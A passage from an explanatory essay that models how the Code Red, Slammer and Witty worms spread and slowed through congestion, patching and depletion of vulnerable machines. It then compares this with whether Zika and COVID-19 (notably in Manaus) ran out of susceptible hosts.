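dS/dt = −β(t) S I − dQ/dt

dR/dt = γ I

dQ/dt = μ S J

β(t) = β0 (1 − I/N)^η

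In the first equation, machines leave the susceptible pool when they are infected or protected. In the second, people clean infected machines at a steady rate γ (gamma). In the third, people protect susceptible machines faster as the worm infects more machines and more people hear about it, and μ (mu) sets how strongly they respond. In the fourth, the infection rate falls from its starting value, β0, as infected machines fill the network with traffic, and the exponent η (eta) sets how sharply it falls.

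With N = 1,000,000, β0 = 0.8/N, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.06/N and η = 3, the modeled number of infected machines still scanning rises and falls much as the hourly counts did. In this solution, the worm has infected only about 60% of the susceptible machines by 19:00 UTC, whereas in Staniford's model it is close to saturation by then.

### How much each cause slowed the worm

Zou and colleagues also simulated the outbreak with neither factor, with each one alone and with both. They plotted the results but did not say how much of the slowdown each factor caused, though their equations and constants allow an estimate. When the worm has infected 60% of the pool, people have protected another 15% and about 25% is still susceptible. Each scanning machine then infects others at about 6% of its original rate. Congestion alone would have cut that rate to about 22%, and the loss of susceptible machines alone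 to about 25%.

In the model, congestion accounts for roughly half the slowdown and the smaller pool of susceptible machines for the other half. Infection had removed four times as many machines from that pool as protection had, so depletion by infection accounts for a large part of the slowdown, though less than half.

These proportions depend on constants that Zou and colleagues chose to make the curve fit, and the evidence for each factor is weaker than the fit suggests. One major router manufacturer reported that Code Red's traffic made some routers run out of memory and restart, but Zou and colleagues cited no measurement of how much this slowed the scanning overall. At Eichmann's site, the infected machines in the hourly count sent an average of 4.3 probes each in hour 11 and 4.6 in hour 14. A severe slowdown should have lowered that average somewhat. This is a rough test, because the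 count left out machines that sent the site no probes in a given hour.

The evidence on cleaning is also mixed. Moore and Shannon wrote in 2001 that "many" infected machines had gone quiet during the day because of patches, reboots or filters. The 2002 paper by Moore and colleagues changed this to "a few". Zou and colleagues read from a CAIDA chart that more than 150,000 had gone quiet before midnight. But most machines that went quiet did so in the last hour, and some may have had fast clocks that triggered the programmed stop early.

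The falling number of probes is evidence against Staniford's simple model for the last hours of the day, but it does not show that 40% of the pool was still uninfected or protected at 19:00.

### When speed changes the total

In Staniford's model, the infection rate K affects only how soon the worm infects every vulnerable machine. In the two-factor model, speed also affects how many machines the worm infects, because people clean and protect machines while it spreads.

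With the constants for Code Red and no programmed stop, the worm eventually infects about three quarters of the pool, and people protect the rest in time. If β0 is a quarter as large and the other constants stay the same, the worm infects only about half. As with the one-week replicator, people protect more of the pool before the slower worm can reach it. Each infected machine also infects fewer others before people clean it.

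A worm can also spread too fast for people to make much difference. Zou and colleagues wrote in 2006 that human countermeasures are the major factor for slow worms and network congestion is the major factor for fast ones. Code Red took most of a day to spread, so both could affect it.

### The return in August

Code Red was programmed to spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month. Some infected machines had inaccurate clocks and kept spreading it after 19 July, and on 1 August the worm began to spread widely again.

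On the morning of August 1, Staniford fitted his equation to the first hours of data and estimated a K of 0.75. He inferred that there were about 45% as many vulnerable machines as in July, and forecast that the worm would saturate early that afternoon, California time. By evening he had revised K to about 0.7 and reported that the worm had "pretty much saturated" (Staniford, 2001, *CRv2 August 1st dynamics*).

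This is better evidence for depletion than the July curve, because he had estimated K and made his forecast before growth slowed, and the programmed stop was still more than two weeks away. The same day, someone on a mailing list for network operators asked why growth was tailing off. In *Code Red growth stats*, claffy (2001) suggested that growth was slowing for the same reason diseases decline when they "run out of hosts to infect". She also pointed out that many people had installed the patch since July.

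It is less clear how many had done so. Staniford's inference relies on K being proportional to the size of the pool if the worm scans at the same rate. CAIDA's measurements allow two other comparisons.

| Evidence | August pool as a share of the July pool |
|---|---|
| K of 0.7 in August and 1.8 in July | 39% |
| K of 0.7 in August and 1.6 in July | 44% |
| Machines from the July outbreak still unpatched around 1 August | 68% |
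| Machines infected on the first day: 275,000 in August, 359,000 in July | 77% |

The third row comes from a survey in which Moore and colleagues probed 10,000 addresses a day, chosen at random from those infected in the July outbreak. It probably overstates the pool of susceptible machines in August, because owners had also switched off or filtered some machines without patching them.

If the July outbreak stopped before it reached saturation, the full July pool was larger than 359,000, and the last row would overstate the August share. If the August pool was 275,000 machines and this was 39% of the July pool, about 700,000 machines were vulnerable in July and the worm had infected only half of them. That would fit the two-factor model better than Staniford's claim of saturation.

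Roessler (2001), in *Code Red, Virus Growth, and some misunderstandings*, defended the claim that the worm reached saturation in both months. He attributed the high counts in August to the longer outbreak, which gave observers more time to identify infected machines. Many computers also receive a new internet address when they reconnect, so a count of addresses can include the same machine more than once. Moore and colleagues saw about two million infected addresses between 2 and 16 August, but never more than about 143,000 active in any ten minutes. Changing addresses inflate counts over several days more than counts over one day, so they may explain only part of the difference between the two months.

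The pool clearly shrank between the two outbreaks, but "roughly halved" is only one plausible estimate. People were slow to patch even after extensive news coverage. In the last week of July, the patched share in CAIDA's survey rose by about 1.5 percentage points a day. It rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned. By 14 August, the patched share was about 60% in the United States and 13% in China.

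### Machines that caught the worm again

Rebooting a computer removed Code Red but did not fix the flaw that the worm exploited. Office computers that people switched off each evening therefore became susceptible again when they came back on the next morning.

Staniford's equation gives a rough estimate of how quickly a newly rebooted machine could catch the worm. When nearly every vulnerable machine is infected and scanning, it takes an average of 1/K hours, which is about 33 minutes with the July value of K and 86 minutes with the August value. The worm infected some machines while their owners were installing the patch. It also infected Microsoft's Windows Update website.

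Zou and colleagues rejected Kephart and White's SIS model for worms, arguing that a cleaned or patched computer is likely to be immune. This is true of patched machines, but a machine that its owner had only rebooted could be infected again, as in the SIS model. The worm could therefore keep circulating among such machines after the first wave had passed.

### Two worms in one pool

On 4 August someone released a second worm, Code Red II. It shared no code with the first but exploited the same flaw in Microsoft's software. It sent seven of every eight probes to addresses close to the infected machine's own, where vulnerable machines were often concentrated.

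Code Red and Code Red II largely shared the same pool of vulnerable machines. Roessler expected Code Red II to infect only machines that an earlier worm had already infected, because the August outbreak had reached saturation. Moore and colleagues saw no rise in total probes after Code Red II's release, but they could not have seen much of one, because their equipment could not tell the two worms apart and few of Code Red II's probes went to distant networks.

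Code Red II could also displace the first worm, because it restarted each machine a day after infecting it and only Code Red II survived a restart. In October 2001 the security company Arbor Networks measured three Code Red II probes for every probe from the first worm, although the ratio probably varied from place to place because Code Red II probed nearby addresses more often than distant ones.

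Staniford and colleagues concluded that competition from Code Red II had suppressed the first worm for a while, but that determining exactly how the two affected each other would take much more study. Researchers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory recorded attacks from 139,000 machines with the first worm and 125,000 with Code Red II. They saw only 20,000 machines with two different worms, counting a third worm called Nimda. Displacement and changing addresses could each explain some of this small overlap.

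Code Red II was programmed to stop on 1 October. The first worm kept returning every month and infected more machines each time. Staniford and colleagues did not know why the number grew. One possibility they raised was that people were connecting new machines, which were vulnerable because Windows 2000 Server installed the web server by default.

Code Red II also left a backdoor on every machine it infected that let anyone control the machine remotely. Nimda, which appeared on 18 September, searched for these backdoors and had at least four other ways to spread. Each machine Code Red II infected was therefore no longer a potential new host for that worm, but became one for Nimda.

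## 2002 to 2005: Slammer, Witty and the limits of speed

Code Red took most of a day to spread. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) forecast in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that later worms could infect every vulnerable machine in minutes or even seconds. They noted that a random-scanning worm spends most of an outbreak finding its first 10,000 machines, because it starts with so few copies, and later wastes time probing addresses that other copies have already tried.

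An attacker could solve the first problem with a list of likely targets, and the second by making the copies coordinate their searches. Staniford and his co-authors simulated this in a pool of 300,000 vulnerable machines. A worm that sent 10 probes a second, slightly faster than Code Red, needed several hours to spread through the pool. At 100 probes a second it needed less than an hour, or about 15 minutes if it also used the list and the coordination. They called this last version a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's fifteen minutes of fame. They estimated that a "flash worm" with a list of nearly all the vulnerable machines could infect almost all of them in under thirty seconds.

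The simulated Warhol worm could also detect that it was running out of hosts. Each copy stopped searching once it had found two infected machines without finding a new one to infect, so the searching died down as the worm approached saturation.

### Slammer

The first very fast worm, Slammer (also known as Sapphire), used neither technique. It began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software for which Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. Moore and colleagues found that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher, because a flaw in Slammer's random number generator kept many copies from ever probing the networks the researchers were monitoring.

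Slammer chose addresses at random, as Code Red had done, but it did not wait for replies. Each machine infected with Code Red sent only about 6 probes a second because it waited for replies, most of which never came, according to Weaver, Staniford and colleagues in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, infected machines sent an average of about 4,000 copies a second, and the fastest that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000.

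Each infected machine thus scanned more than 600 times as fast as one with Code Red. The outbreak as a whole grew only about 260 times as fast, going by the published doubling times of 8.5 seconds and 37 minutes. Much of the difference comes from Slammer's smaller pool, which lowered K. (A later paper by four of Slammer's analysts calls the 8.5 seconds a "time constant", which supports reading it as 1/K. The actual doubling time was then about 6 seconds.)

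The formula for K also gives a rough estimate of how many machines were vulnerable. With a K of 6.7 per minute and 240,000 probes a minute from each infected machine, the total is about 120,000 of the 4.3 billion addresses. Slammer infected about a fifth as many machines as Code Red by the recorded count, and perhaps a third as many in reality.

### Out of bandwidth, then out of hosts

For about the first 40 seconds, Slammer's growth matched the logistic model. Then local connections began to fill up. If one infected machine was already using all of an office's bandwidth, a second one there added nothing to the worm's total scanning.

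Slammer's scanning rate levelled off after about three minutes, at 55 million probes a second. Infected machines had early on averaged 4,000 probes a second each, and at that speed fewer than 14,000 of them could have produced the total. The worm went on to infect at least five times that many machines, but the total rate did not increase.

This changes the mathematics of the outbreak. In the logistic model, the rate of new infections depends on the number of infected machines as well as on the share still susceptible. With the total number of probes fixed, only the susceptible share matters:

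ds/dt = −(55 million / 4.3 billion) × s ≈ −0.013 s

The worm infects about 1.3% of the remaining machines every second, however many it has already infected. At that rate, it infects half of them in less than a minute and 90% in three minutes. Moore and colleagues more cautiously estimated that the worm would need a little over ten minutes to scan 90% of the internet at its full rate.

The worm therefore stopped growing exponentially because it ran short of bandwidth, before a lack of hosts ended the outbreak. The evidence for congestion is much more direct than for Code Red, because several monitoring sites recorded the probe rate levelling off abruptly within minutes, long before anyone was filtering the traffic.

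### Witty

Witty attacked firewall and intrusion-detection software made by Internet Security Systems, so every machine it infected belonged to someone who had tried to protect it. The security company eEye published the flaw on 18 March 2004, and the worm appeared the following evening. A patched version had been available since 9 March. But Weaver and Ellis (2004) point out in *Analyzing the Attacker* that the release notes for one of the products did not mention a security flaw, so its users had little reason to update quickly.

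Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimated that only about 12,000 machines were vulnerable to Witty. Like Slammer, Witty fitted into one packet and sent copies as fast as each connection allowed. The number of active infected machines levelled off after about 45 minutes. Shannon and Moore gave no doubling time, but they counted 160 infected machines after 30 seconds. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, estimated that the total infected after 1,000 seconds was about a third of the total after 75 minutes. Together these figures imply a doubling time of about three minutes.

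The pool may have been somewhat larger than 12,000 machines. In *Witty once more*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, Mikko (2004) thought that figure was too low because many machines crashed before anyone could observe them and others were behind firewalls that hid their traffic.

Witty's speed made a pool this small worth attacking, although it could not make the pool any bigger. At Code Red's scanning rate, infections among 12,000 machines would double about every 12 hours, and a worm that started from one machine would need six or seven days to infect half of them. Many owners could have installed the patch by then. People had considered pools of 20,000 machines or fewer fairly safe from scanning worms, but Moore and colleagues had warned after Slammer that they no longer were.

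A mistake in how Witty chose addresses created something close to an experiment on depletion. Kumar and colleagues found that the worm could never generate about 10% of all internet addresses and generated another 10% twice as often as the rest. If a third of the machines scanned at the normal rate are infected by a given moment, two thirds are still uninfected. Among machines scanned twice as often, two thirds of two thirds should still be uninfected, which leaves 56% infected. After 1,000 seconds, the observed infected share of these machines was about half.

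Growth then levelled off earlier among the machines that received twice as many probes. Depletion can explain this, because the worm had already infected a larger share of that group. Congestion and patching cannot easily explain it, because they should have affected both groups at about the same time. This is better evidence of depletion than the overall shape of any Code Red curve.

### The first ten seconds

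Witty infected 110 machines in its first ten seconds, far more than one copy could have infected by probing random addresses one at a time. Shannon and Moore concluded that the attacker had either prepared a list of targets or already controlled those machines. Kumar and colleagues argued that the attacker used a list, which included machines at a US military base.

Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) offers another explanation. Some of the vulnerable products ran on network sensors, which inspect all traffic to a range of addresses. A sensor that watches 16 million addresses is 16 million times as likely to receive a random probe as a machine with one address. The US Army had many such sensors. The worm padded its packets with leftover data from each machine's memory, and nearly all later infections can be traced through that data to two machines that the attacker infected directly.

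If this is right, the pool consisted of sensors that the worm found within seconds and ordinary machines that it took most of an hour to find. Hosts can be unequally exposed even when a worm scans addresses at random. The dispute makes little difference to the outcome, since Weaver and Ellis estimated that Witty would have spread worldwide in under two hours even without a head start.

### Killing the host

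Witty sent 20,000 copies of itself, overwrote a random piece of the machine's hard disk, and repeated the cycle until the machine crashed. Within 12 hours, half of the infected machines had stopped sending copies. Filtering and cleaning contributed, but Shannon and Moore believed the damage to the disks was the main reason.

In the SIR model, killing hosts raises the removal rate γ and so lowers R0. How much this matters depends on how many copies a machine sends before it dies. With 12,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, the 20,000 random probes in each of Witty's cycles would find an average of 0.056 vulnerable machines. If Witty had destroyed each machine after one cycle, its R0 would have been 0.056 and it would have died out almost immediately. For R0 to reach 1, each machine had to survive for an average of about 18 cycles.

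Most infected machines lasted long enough to spread the worm. The average one sent 357 packets a second, or about 15 million in 12 hours, enough to find some 43 vulnerable machines at the start of the outbreak. A few very fast machines pull that average up. Most sent between 11 and 60 packets a second, enough to find between one and seven vulnerable machines in 12 hours. The damage therefore did little to slow the spread, and Weaver and Ellis took this as a sign that the worm's author knew how worms behave.

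The size of the pool also determines how destructive a worm can be. In a pool of 360,000 machines, like Code Red's, 20,000 probes would find about 1.7 vulnerable machines, so a worm could destroy each host after a single cycle and still spread. In a small pool, a worm has to leave its hosts working for longer to spread.

Witty's damage to infected machines shortened the period after the peak, since a machine that no longer starts cannot scan or be infected again until somebody repairs it. CAIDA (2004) still saw hundreds of additional vulnerable machines become active on Saturday morning as people switched them on. The same happened on Sunday and Monday, with fewer uninfected machines left each time.

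### Three worms compared

The doubling times in the table are estimated from each worm's growth, with the published figures in brackets. The traffic figure for Code Red is a rough calculation based on 6 to 11 probes a second per machine and 40 bytes per probe.

| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer, January 2003 | Witty, March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 23 minutes (37 minutes) | 6 seconds (8.5 seconds) | about 3 minutes |
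| Machines infected | 359,000 | at least 75,000 | about 12,000 |
| Peak traffic | about 1 gigabit a second | 165 gigabits a second | 90 gigabits a second |
| Main harm | Labour and cost of finding and repairing infected machines | Congestion that cut off uninfected machines and services | Damaged hard disks |

The slowest worm infected the most machines. Three worms that attacked different software can't establish a general rule, but the result fits the final size equation. Each worm infected most, or at least a large part, of the machines it could reach, and the number of machines running the vulnerable software set the maximum.

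The traffic row follows a different order. Slammer had a fifth as many machines as Code Red but produced more than a hundred times as much traffic. Witty had a sixth as many machines as Slammer but produced about half as much traffic.

### Harm to machines the worm never infected

Slammer caused harm by filling networks with traffic, though it contained no instruction to damage anything. A count of infected machines therefore leaves out most of the people it affected.

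Slammer disrupted an emergency call centre outside Seattle that served two police departments and at least 14 fire departments, and dispatchers worked with paper and pencil for hours, CBS News reported. Almost 13,000 Bank of America cash machines could not process transactions for most of Saturday, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Continental Airlines cancelled and delayed flights, and internet providers in South Korea had to suspend their services.

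*Inside the Slammer Worm* attributes the large majority of disruptions to infected machines on the victim's own network. A site's internet connection was usually much slower than its internal connections, so one infected machine could fill that connection and cut off every other machine at the site. The large number of packets and new destinations also crashed routers and switches, including several at the University of California, Berkeley.

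Traffic from outside was a smaller problem for most sites. At the worm's peak, a network with 65,000 addresses would have received about 840 probes a second, or 2.7 megabits. A single infected machine with a fast connection could send more than thirty times as much. The main internet backbones generally kept up, but Wei, Mirkovic and Swany (2005) note in *Distributed Worm Simulation with a Realistic Internet Model* that heavy scanning can make the routers that direct traffic between networks fail, which affects routing worldwide.

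Slammer's very high scanning rate made it spread quickly, and the traffic from that scanning also did the harm. The worm stopped growing when it ran out of machines to infect, but the traffic and the harm continued, which is a serious objection to measuring an outbreak by its hosts.

The pool of vulnerable machines still mattered, but most disruptions depended on how many sites had at least one. An organisation with ten vulnerable database servers could have patched nine and still lost its connection.

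### No time to respond

Slammer's speed also increased the number of infections, because people had no time to protect the machines it had not yet reached. Many sites began blocking Slammer's packets within an hour, and Weaver and colleagues dated the first substantial response to two or three hours after the outbreak began. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory contained its problem within two hours of discovering it, according to LBNL's *Lab Quickly Clamps Down on Slammer Worm* (2003). These reactions were quick for a Friday night in the United States and reduced the congestion, but the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable machine.

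Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because its packets were simple to recognise and used a port that few essential services needed. Moore and colleagues pointed out that if the worm had attacked ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic might have done more harm than the worm.

CAIDA's *Reaction times* considers how quickly defenders must react to keep a worm to 10% of vulnerable machines for a day. Against a slow worm that sends 10 probes a second from each infected machine, they have less than 25 minutes if they block the addresses of infected machines, or less than three hours if they block packets that contain the worm. At 4,000 probes a second, with the same number of vulnerable machines, these times fall to at most 4 seconds and 27 seconds. Defenders would have had somewhat longer against Slammer because fewer machines were vulnerable to it. Weaver and colleagues put the time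 available at between 30 seconds and a minute, so only an automatic defence could have worked.

Speed could have made the aftermath worse too. Moore and colleagues observed that a worm could stop scanning after ten minutes and lie dormant on 75,000 machines. Defenders would then need hours or days to identify the attack, and might never find many of the infected machines.

The objection is correct, but the extra loss is limited to the machines that defenders would otherwise have saved during the outbreak. In the two-factor model of Code Red, people protect about a quarter of the pool in time, and a worm as fast as Slammer would have infected that quarter as well. Everyone who had installed Microsoft's patch in the six months before Slammer was safe no matter how fast the worm spread. Witty struck little more than a day after the public announcement of the flaw it exploited, so far fewer people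 could protect their machines beforehand.

### Half a second

In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004) wrote that they had "grossly over-estimated" the time in the thirty-second forecast. They simulated a flash worm about the size of Slammer, with a list of one million vulnerable machines. The first machine sent the worm to 9,260 others, each of which passed it on to 107 more. They based the speeds of the 9,260 intermediate machines on the fastest 5% of Witty's hosts and the delays on internet measurements.

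The simulated worm infected 95% of the machines in 510 milliseconds and 99% in 1.2 seconds. A version that had to open a connection first, as Code Red did, needed 1.3 seconds to infect 95%. In *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, Nicol (2006) noted that the 510-millisecond result depends on the attacker finding machines with a lot of spare bandwidth, including one that can send 750 megabits a second to start the outbreak.

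A flash worm would not slow down the way a random-scanning worm does, because it sends copies only to machines on its list and generally tries each one once. It would waste few probes and stop at the end of the list. It would also need only about 10 gigabits a second in total, far less than Slammer, so it could spread much faster while causing less congestion.

The worm can infect only the vulnerable machines on its list, so it never attempts any that the attacker missed. Listing protected machines also reduces infections, because they can't pass the worm on. If 10% of the listed machines are protected, the simulated design infects 81% of the list and misses another 9% that were vulnerable. A design in which each machine infects only two others needs about twenty steps, and if 20% of the list is protected, it fails almost completely unless the attacker builds in backup routes.

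Stefan Savage, another of Slammer's analysts, called the debate over such speeds "literally an academic point" in slides for a University of Washington course, since Slammer was already "way faster than people". A worm that spread in half a second instead of ten minutes would make little difference to human defenders who need an hour to respond. It would matter to automatic defences, which might have to delay suspicious traffic until they could tell whether it was a worm. Staniford and his co-authors thought that defenders' best hope for the time being was to keep lists of vulnerable machines away from attackers.

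## 2016 to 2023: whether Zika, COVID-19 and mpox ran out of hosts

Every machine infected with Code Red or Slammer sent probes across the internet, so researchers could count a large share of them. Infected people are harder to count. Many never have symptoms or get tested, so epidemiologists have to estimate how many susceptible people are left. People also become more careful as that number falls, and both changes slow an epidemic. Zika, COVID-19 and mpox all declined steeply in places where depletion was a plausible cause, but this was difficult to prove.

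### Zika

Mosquitoes carry the Zika virus from person to person, and infection during pregnancy can severely damage the baby's brain. Doctors confirmed the first Brazilian case in May 2015, and the virus spread through the Americas over the next two years. In July 2016 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London forecast in *Science* that the Latin American epidemic would end within about three years as people became immune. They did not expect another large epidemic there for at least a decade.

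Forecasts of when the Zika epidemic would end were right. *Leveraging multiple data types to estimate the size of the Zika epidemic* reports far fewer cases in 2018 and 2019. According to *ZikaPLAN*, an overview of a research programme that modelled 90 major cities in 35 countries, the epidemic was mostly over before 2018. *Projecting the end of the Zika virus epidemic in Latin America* attributes this to high immunity across the region's cities. The seasons changed how fast the virus spread but made little difference to the eventual depletion of susceptible people.

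Confirmed Zika cases are a poor guide to how many people were still susceptible. *Impact of age-specific immunity on the timing and burden* counts just over 220,000 confirmed cases by the start of 2018 and estimates that they made up 1.02% of all infections, plus or minus 0.93 percentage points. The central estimate implies about 22 million infections, but the range runs from 11 million to more than 240 million. In a region of roughly 640 million people, 22 million infections would be far too few to deplete the supply of susceptible people across the region, while 240 million might be enough.

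Antibody surveys are more direct, because antibodies show that a person has had the infection. *Assessing vulnerability for future Zika virus outbreaks using seroprevalence data* suggests that herd immunity, the level of immunity at which an infection declines even if people live normally, requires 60 to 70% of residents to have Zika antibodies. Surveys had found levels that high in only a few South American cities. The study compared surveys from 119 places with how well the local environment suited the virus, and rated 69 of them at high risk of another outbreak. Depletion probably ended the epidemic in some cities, but it explains the decline less well in places where most people had escaped infection.

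### Curves that predicted an early end

Ferguson's forecast accounted for the number of susceptible people. Forecasts that only extend a curve leave that number out, and some have failed badly. In 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir applied Farr's method to AIDS in the United States, using cases up to 1987. According to *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, they took each year's growth ratio to be 0.8647 times the previous year's.

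With that constant, even an epidemic doubling every year must start to shrink within five years. Bregman and Langmuir expected about 200,000 cases in total and very few new ones by the mid-1990s. By the end of 2003 the country had recorded more than 900,000 cases. A broader definition of AIDS explains some of the gap. But in 1987 the epidemic was still growing, though more slowly, and people with HIV can remain infectious for years.

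Forecasters tried the same approach again in 2020. *COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law* used it to predict the rise and fall of outbreaks around the world. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle fitted bell-shaped curves to deaths, and in early April it projected about 60,000 American deaths by August. The country passed that number before the end of April. Like Farr's curves, these were not based on an epidemiological mechanism, a weakness that *A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data* points out.

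A model that includes susceptible people can still forecast badly. In late April 2020, Sweden's public health authority predicted that the country would approach herd immunity in May, according to *An Ultrametric Random Walk Model for Disease Spread*. Sweden had not done so by the end of June. The models behind the prediction treated the population as uniform.

### The most exposed people catch it first

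The SIR model leaves out differences between people. People with many contacts tend to catch an infection early and spread it to more people. Their immunity therefore slows an epidemic more than immunity in the same number of people chosen at random.

Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, calculated how much differences in age and social activity could affect herd immunity to COVID-19. They divided a population into six age groups and three levels of social activity, using contact rates between age groups from a survey. They then simulated an epidemic under restrictions just loose enough for the population to have herd immunity when the restrictions ended.

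With an R0 of 2.5, a uniform population reaches herd immunity when 60% of people have had the infection. In a model that divides people by age group, the threshold falls to 55.8%. It falls to 46.3% if the model divides them by activity level instead, and to 43% if it uses both. The table shows the calculation for activity levels alone.

| Activity level | Share of the population | Contacts compared with average activity | Share of early infections they cause | Infected by the time of herd immunity |
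|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | Half | 4% | 26% |
| Average | 50% | The same | 32% | 45% |
| High | 25% | Double | 64% | 70% |

The most active quarter of the population causes almost two thirds of early infections, because these people are more likely both to catch the virus and to pass it on. Once 70% of them are immune, the virus has lost most of the hosts who spread it most. If a vaccine instead protected the same share of the population (46%) at random, R would still be about 1.35 and the epidemic would grow.

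Without any restrictions, an epidemic with an R0 of 2.5 would eventually infect 89% of a uniform population and about 75% of a population split into the three activity groups, according to the final size equation.

Britton and colleagues chose the activity levels arbitrarily and called the 43% an illustration, not a best estimate. They also assumed that immunity lasts, that restrictions reduce all contacts by the same proportion, and that each person's activity level never changes.

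### How much do people differ?

The threshold depends heavily on how much people differ. A common measure of this is the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a standard choice for quantities that vary widely, then:

R = R0 × s^(1 + CV²)

As before, s is the share of people still susceptible, and a CV of 0 gives the SIR model's R = R0 × s. With a larger CV, R falls faster than the pool shrinks, because the people who leave the pool first are the easiest to infect. Setting R to 1 gives the threshold:

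share infected at the threshold = 1 − R0^(−1/(1 + CV²))

If people differ in their number of contacts instead, 2CV² replaces CV², because contacts affect both catching the virus and passing it on. The table shows the thresholds for an R0 of 2.5.

| CV | People differ in susceptibility | People differ in contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 46% |
| 1 | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 17% | 10% |

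The activity levels that Britton and colleagues chose have a CV of about 0.5, and the formula reproduces their 46%. In 2020 Gabriela Gomes and colleagues fitted such models to COVID-19 outbreaks and estimated thresholds of around 10 to 20%. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* cited this result in arguing against lockdowns. Gomes and colleagues later estimated higher thresholds from longer records of deaths in England and Scotland. In *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2022) still maintained that variation puts the threshold below that of a uniform population.

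The direction of the effect isn't in doubt, but its size is disputed. Carlsson, Wittsten and colleagues (2023) call variation in susceptibility "almost impossible to measure or quantify" in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*. A modeller who estimates the CV from the epidemic curve may mistake the effect of cautious behaviour for variation between people, since both make cases level off early.

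In another objection, Alexei Tkachenko and colleagues argued in 2021 that much of the variation in contacts is temporary. Someone who goes to many parties this month may stay at home the next. An epidemic slows after infecting the people who are most active at the time, but other people then become more active, and it can grow again. On this view, unequal contact can suppress an outbreak for a while before many people have been infected, but it doesn't give lasting herd immunity.

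### Manaus

Manaus, a city of more than two million people in the Brazilian Amazon, had a largely uncontrolled COVID-19 epidemic in 2020. Deaths peaked in early May. Cases then fell and stayed fairly low for months, even though the city relaxed its restrictions.

In *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon*, Buss, Prete and colleagues (2020) tested stored samples from blood donors. After correcting for test errors and for the donors' age and sex, they estimated that 4.8% of residents had antibodies in April, 44.5% in May and 52.5% in June. By October only 25.8% of donors tested positive. The number of people who have ever had the virus cannot fall, so antibodies must have faded below the level the test could detect.

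To correct for this, Buss and colleagues assumed that people lost detectable antibodies at an exponentially declining rate and that few people caught the virus in July and August. They estimated that 76% of the population had been infected by October (confidence interval 67 to 98%), but advised caution about the result. *SARS-CoV-2 antibody dynamics in blood donors and COVID-19 epidemiology* (Prete, Buss and colleagues, 2022) later measured the fading in repeat blood donors and estimated 75% for December. This method is better, but the estimate comes from much the same research group and also relies on blood donors.

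With an R0 of 2.5 to 3, a uniform population reaches herd immunity when 60 to 67% of people have been infected, and 89 to 94% are infected by the end of the epidemic. The estimate of 76% lies between these two ranges. Buss and colleagues thought that restrictions, cautious behaviour and uneven mixing could explain why the virus had not infected more people. Uneven mixing alone might explain this, since the three activity levels above give a final size of about 75%, but those levels were arbitrary. Science News' *A Brazilian city devastated by COVID-19 may have reached herd immunity* reported the early findings, but its headline soon looked premature.

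### The second wave

Manaus hospitals admitted 552 COVID-19 patients in the first 19 days of December 2020 and 3,431 in the first 19 days of January. Sabino, Buss and colleagues (2021), in *Resurgence of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, despite high seroprevalence*, offered four possible explanations, which could all be partly true: the first wave had infected fewer people than estimated, immunity had faded, a new variant could evade immunity, or a new variant spread more easily. They doubted that behaviour was responsible, because people had been moving around less since mid-November.

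Several modellers think the first wave was smaller. Wei, Musa and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling of Waning of Immunity and Reinfection Induced Antibody Boosting of SARS-CoV-2*, reproduced the two waves with 30% of residents infected in the first and 40% in the second. *Attack rate and the price of SARS-CoV-2 herd immunity in Brazil* has the attack rate reaching 77% only in May 2021, after both waves. He, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling the unexpected dynamics of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil*, also examined the mismatch between the 76% estimate and the second wave.

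If only 52.5% of residents had been immune, R would have been about 1.4, assuming an R0 of 3 and random mixing. That is enough for a second wave, though a smaller one than the first, but it makes the quiet months harder to explain. Prete and colleagues found that by July 2020 people in Manaus were moving around as much as before the pandemic. With an R of 1.4, cases should then have surged well before December.

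Fading immunity probably contributed less. Most people infected in the first wave had caught the virus seven or eight months before the second, and a British study of health workers had found few reinfections within six months. Faria, Mellan and colleagues (2021), in *Genomics and epidemiology of the P.1 SARS-CoV-2 lineage in Manaus, Brazil*, included fading immunity in their model and concluded that it was unlikely to explain the second wave on its own.

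The evidence for a new variant is stronger. Faria and colleagues estimated that the P.1 variant, later called Gamma, arose around mid-November. Its share of sequenced samples rose from zero to 87% in about seven weeks. Using a model, they estimated that Gamma was 1.7 to 2.4 times as transmissible as earlier variants and evaded 21 to 46% of the protection from an earlier infection.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 75% of residents had been infected and were fully protected against the old virus, which had an R0 of 2.5. Its R would be 2.5 × 0.25, or about 0.6. If Gamma was twice as transmissible and evaded 32% of the protection, earlier infections would block only 51% of its transmission. Gamma's R would be 5 × 0.49, or about 2.5, the same as the old virus had when nobody was immune.

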